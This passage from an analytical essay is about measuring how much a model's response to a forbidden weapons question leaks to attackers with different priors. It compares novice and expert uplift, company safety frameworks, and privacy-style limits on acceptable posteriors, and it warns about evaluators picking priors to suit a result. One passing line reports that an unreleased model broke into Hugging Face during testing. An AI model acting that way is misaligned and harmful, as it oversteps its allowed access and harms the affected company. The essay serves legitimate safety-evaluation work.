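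Some of the wording, such as "limited resources", describes money, equipment and staff rather than knowledge. It could apply to a schoolchild or to a biologist with a doctorate working alone, and their priors would be very different. If a model completes the whole task without human intervention, as in the other half of OpenAI's Critical threshold, the user's prior hardly matters. The user could end up with a weapon and still not know the forbidden answer, so leakage is the wrong measure for this kind of risk.

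### Why a novice test says little about experts

A model that leaks little to novices may still leak a lot to experts. On a question about something new, even an expert might start with a prior of 0.10, the same as a novice. Suppose the response multiplies the expert's odds by 20 but the novice's by only 1.5, because the novice doesn't understand most of it. It then leaks 1.92 bits to the expert and 0.07 to the novice, so an evaluator who tested only novices would judge it nearly harmless.

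Novice and expert tests also differ in their questions, because novice thresholds concern known weapons and expert thresholds concern novel ones. A novice test therefore usually leaves out the questions on which an expert has something to learn. A model could also teach novices a lot of textbook material without helping a specialist. *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists "novice uplift" and "expert enhancement" as separate routes to misuse of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities.

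Smaller gains for experts can fall outside the main thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, reuses the High and Critical descriptions for Tiers 2 and 3. It places a model that gives experts only "minor uplift" in Tier 1, along with models that add little beyond what a search engine provides. This is sensible if experts are already close to success whatever the model does, but less reassuring if a small gain is all that a capable group still needs.

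Novel threats also make leakage hard to calculate, because IIL requires the evaluator to know the correct answer. One partial solution is to use unpublished results. OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, which Turner describes, uses 21 private experimental results from seven academics. The model receives a hypothesis and some context, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI tests only the model, but an evaluator could give similar questions to experts and record their probabilities before and after they consult a model. The experts couldn't have looked up the answers, so their priors would show how well they can predict something new.

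Anthropic has reached different conclusions on the two tests for the same model. In September 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons, but concluded that the model did not reach CB-2. In its February report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not give well-resourced actors uplift on novel weapons, and could not help novices enough for them to develop such weapons. Assessing one type of weapon at two levels of attacker knowledge is more informative than assuming that only experts would try to develop it.

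### Policies that change

A company can rewrite the policy that justifies its prior. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company acted after two events unrelated to biology: it found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

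The biological thresholds of April 2025 appear to have remained in use, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement by early December. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17 and rated both High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

If an evaluation uses the attacker described in a policy, outsiders can compare it with a public commitment. That commitment has some legal weight, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The companies have mostly said which attackers they want to stop, but not how much those attackers would have to learn for the risk to be unacceptable. Stelling and colleagues gave all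 12 companies less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, because the frameworks often rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

### Stating acceptable posteriors instead

Statistical agencies have a similar problem when they publish totals from confidential data. *Prior-itizing Privacy* (Kazan and Reiter, 2023) offers a way to avoid settling on one prior. The agency states the highest posterior it would accept for each possible prior. For each of these limits, it finds the largest value of ε, the privacy parameter from differential privacy, that keeps the attacker's posterior within the limit. It then uses the smallest of those values, which meets the strictest limit.

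The agency can allow different increases in an attacker's belief at different priors. It might accept a tenfold rise from 0.001, which leaves the belief at only 0.01, but no more than a 1.2-fold rise from 0.4. In one example, a healthcare provider that wants to publish counts of cancer patients lets an attacker's belief that a particular person is among them triple or rise to 0.10, whichever is higher. If the attacker already knows the person's demographic details, the strictest case is a prior of 1 in 30, where both limits give a posterior of 0.10. This gives an ε of about 1.17, which lets the attacker's odds grow by a factor of up to about 3.2.

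The same procedure can set a limit for a forbidden question. The largest acceptable likelihood ratio is the highest acceptable posterior odds divided by the prior odds. The acceptable posteriors below are invented.

| Attacker | Prior | Highest acceptable posterior | Largest acceptable likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently wrong | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.4 |
| Novice | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Half-informed | 0.50 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
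| Expert | 0.95 | 0.99 | 5.2 |

The novice's row is the strictest, so the provider would allow responses that favour the correct option by up to 3 to 1. The 20-to-1 response fails for all four attackers, so the provider can refuse it without deciding which attacker is typical.

Setting the same maximum increase for every attacker works badly. If no belief may more than triple, the confidently wrong attacker's belief can rise only from 0.02 to 0.06. This limits the response to about 3.1 to 1 to prevent a belief that is still far too weak to act on. The half-informed attacker and the expert face no limit, because beliefs of 0.50 and 0.95 can't triple. Kazan and Reiter warn agencies about both problems.

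Their theorem doesn't carry over with the procedure. It assumes that an attacker's beliefs about everyone else's data don't depend on the person under attack. They point out that without this assumption, general knowledge can raise an attacker's belief without limit, and forbidden answers are mostly general knowledge. A provider also can't weaken a paragraph as exactly as an agency can add noise to a count, so it would have to estimate the likelihood ratio of each response.

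Still, the approach is an improvement because it depends on how confident the provider is willing to let an attacker become, rather than on how much the attacker knows, which the provider often can't determine. The provider has to make this judgement about risk anyway and can explain it in public.

### Reporting several priors

If the evidence doesn't support a single prior, an evaluator can report results for more than one. The table shows four ways to do this for the 20-to-1 response.

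| Format | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named priors | 1.56 bits at 0.25, 0.89 at 0.50, 0.07 at 0.95 | Omits attackers between or outside these points |
| Whole curve | A figure for every prior from 0 to 1 | Needs an assumption about the wrong options |
| Range over a limited set | 0.67 to 1.92 bits for priors from 0.05 to 0.60 | Depends on where the set ends |
| Average with published weights | 1.28 bits for 70% novices, 20% half-informed and 10% experts | Conceals differences between attackers |

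Named priors are the easiest to understand, and readers can see at once that novices and experts differ. They should include at least one attacker who believes something false. Without the confidently wrong attacker, who gains 1.12 bits, a reader could conclude from the first row that leakage always falls as the prior rises.

The curve gives the most information. If the attacker spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, or the response counts equally against all of them, a short formula describes it, with p for the prior:

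IIL = [20p / (1 + 19p)] × log₂[20 / (1 + 19p)]

With curves, readers can use whatever prior they think is right. Curves also show when the ranking of two responses depends on the prior. Suppose a technical response is worth 2 to 1 to the novice and 10 to 1 to the half-informed attacker, while a plainly written one is worth 6 to 1 to both. The technical response leaks less than the plain one to the novice (0.27 bits versus 0.94) but more to the half-informed attacker (0.78 bits versus 0.67). An evaluator who reported only one of these attackers would hide this reversal.

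A single curve isn't enough when the response rules out only some of the wrong options. In the earlier example, attackers who all started at 0.25 gained between almost nothing and 1.47 bits. The evaluator can draw a separate curve for each of a few plausible mistaken beliefs, or shade the area between the highest and lowest curves.

A range of priors suits cases where experts can agree on limits but not on a single number. The evaluator has to search the whole range, not only the highest and lowest expert estimates, because leakage can peak between them. For example, the 20-to-1 response leaks 1.72 bits at a prior of 0.05 and 0.67 bits at 0.60, but its maximum is 1.92 bits, at a prior near 0.10.

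An average is useful when a decision needs one number, as long as the evaluator also publishes the weights and the figure for each attacker type. A reader who thinks the attackers are 20% novices, 50% half-informed and 30% experts can then calculate an average of 0.78 bits, which they couldn't do from the figure of 1.28 bits alone.

For most purposes, a few named priors with a range around each would probably serve readers best, and the curve can be included for anyone who wants to test another attacker. Reporting several figures still requires judgement. Someone has to explain why the set of priors stops at 0.05, and the provider has to decide what to do when measured leakage is above its limit for the novice but below it for the expert.

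### Choosing a prior for its result

A sceptic could object that evaluators can choose a prior to get whatever answer they want. Suppose a provider refuses any response that leaks more than 0.5 bits. Using correct calculations, the provider could approve the 20-to-1 response by assuming the attacker is an expert, and a critic could condemn it by assuming the attacker is a novice.

A sensitivity test shows how much the choice of prior matters by finding the priors at which the decision would change. The 20-to-1 response leaks more than 0.5 bits for every prior from about 0.007 to 0.69. To approve it, a provider would have to argue that nearly all its attackers start above that range, or so far below it that the response barely helps them. The decision is the same whether a novice starts at 0.10 or 0.40, so people who disagree about that don't need to settle it.

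If the limit is 1.5 bits, the same response exceeds it only for priors from about 0.035 to 0.27. For a novice with a prior of 0.25, the response exceeds the limit, but an evaluator who estimated that prior at 0.28 would approve it. A survey of ten people couldn't distinguish 0.25 from 0.28, so the evaluator should report that the evidence is insufficient to decide. The provider can then pay for a better measurement or err on the side of refusing.

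Fixing the prior before testing removes the temptation to adjust it afterwards. The evaluator would need to record how the attacker is defined, how the prior is measured or estimated, the questions, the leakage measure and the limit. The evaluator should also record any rule for leaving out questions, since leaving out those on which the attacker is already nearly certain changes which priors go into the average.

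Companies already do part of this. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that indicate a model may have crossed a capability threshold, and it has treated models as having crossed one when it couldn't rule that out. But the final decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some discretion is necessary because tests can turn out to be flawed. Discretion also lets the company set aside an unwelcome result, so the company needs to publish its reasons for using it.

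A company can still commit in advance to a prior that suits it. Publishing the reasons for its choice makes that harder, particularly if they refer to a measurement others can repeat. An outside body could also choose the priors, or at least add some that the company doesn't know about while preparing the model. Safety organisations and critics have their own reasons to prefer alarming numbers, so the same requirements should apply to them.

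A legitimate comparison using Kazan and Reiter's procedure can easily turn into working backwards from a result. In one example, a county wants to publish its number of infant deaths with added noise. It wants less than a 10% chance that the noise changes whether the county appears to meet a national target, even if the true rate is only 0.25 deaths per 1,000 births from the target. Only the most permissive of the example's privacy profiles achieves this, and it lets an attacker's belief grow fivefold or reach 0.50, whichever is higher. An agency may reasonably decide that the accuracy is worth the risk. It should then say that it accepted more risk for the sake of accuracy, and publish the stricter profiles it rejected.

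The same openness would help when an evaluator has good reason to revise a prior. If novices come to know more about a subject and the evaluator raises their assumed prior from 0.25 to 0.50, the leakage of the 20-to-1 response falls from 1.56 to 0.89 bits even though the model hasn't changed. Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders can't easily tell justified changes to safety frameworks from weakened commitments when companies don't log and explain their changes. An evaluator can help outsiders tell the difference by reporting results under both the old and new priors for at least one round of tests. Any drop that appears only under the new prior then comes from the changed assumption about attackers, not from better safeguards.
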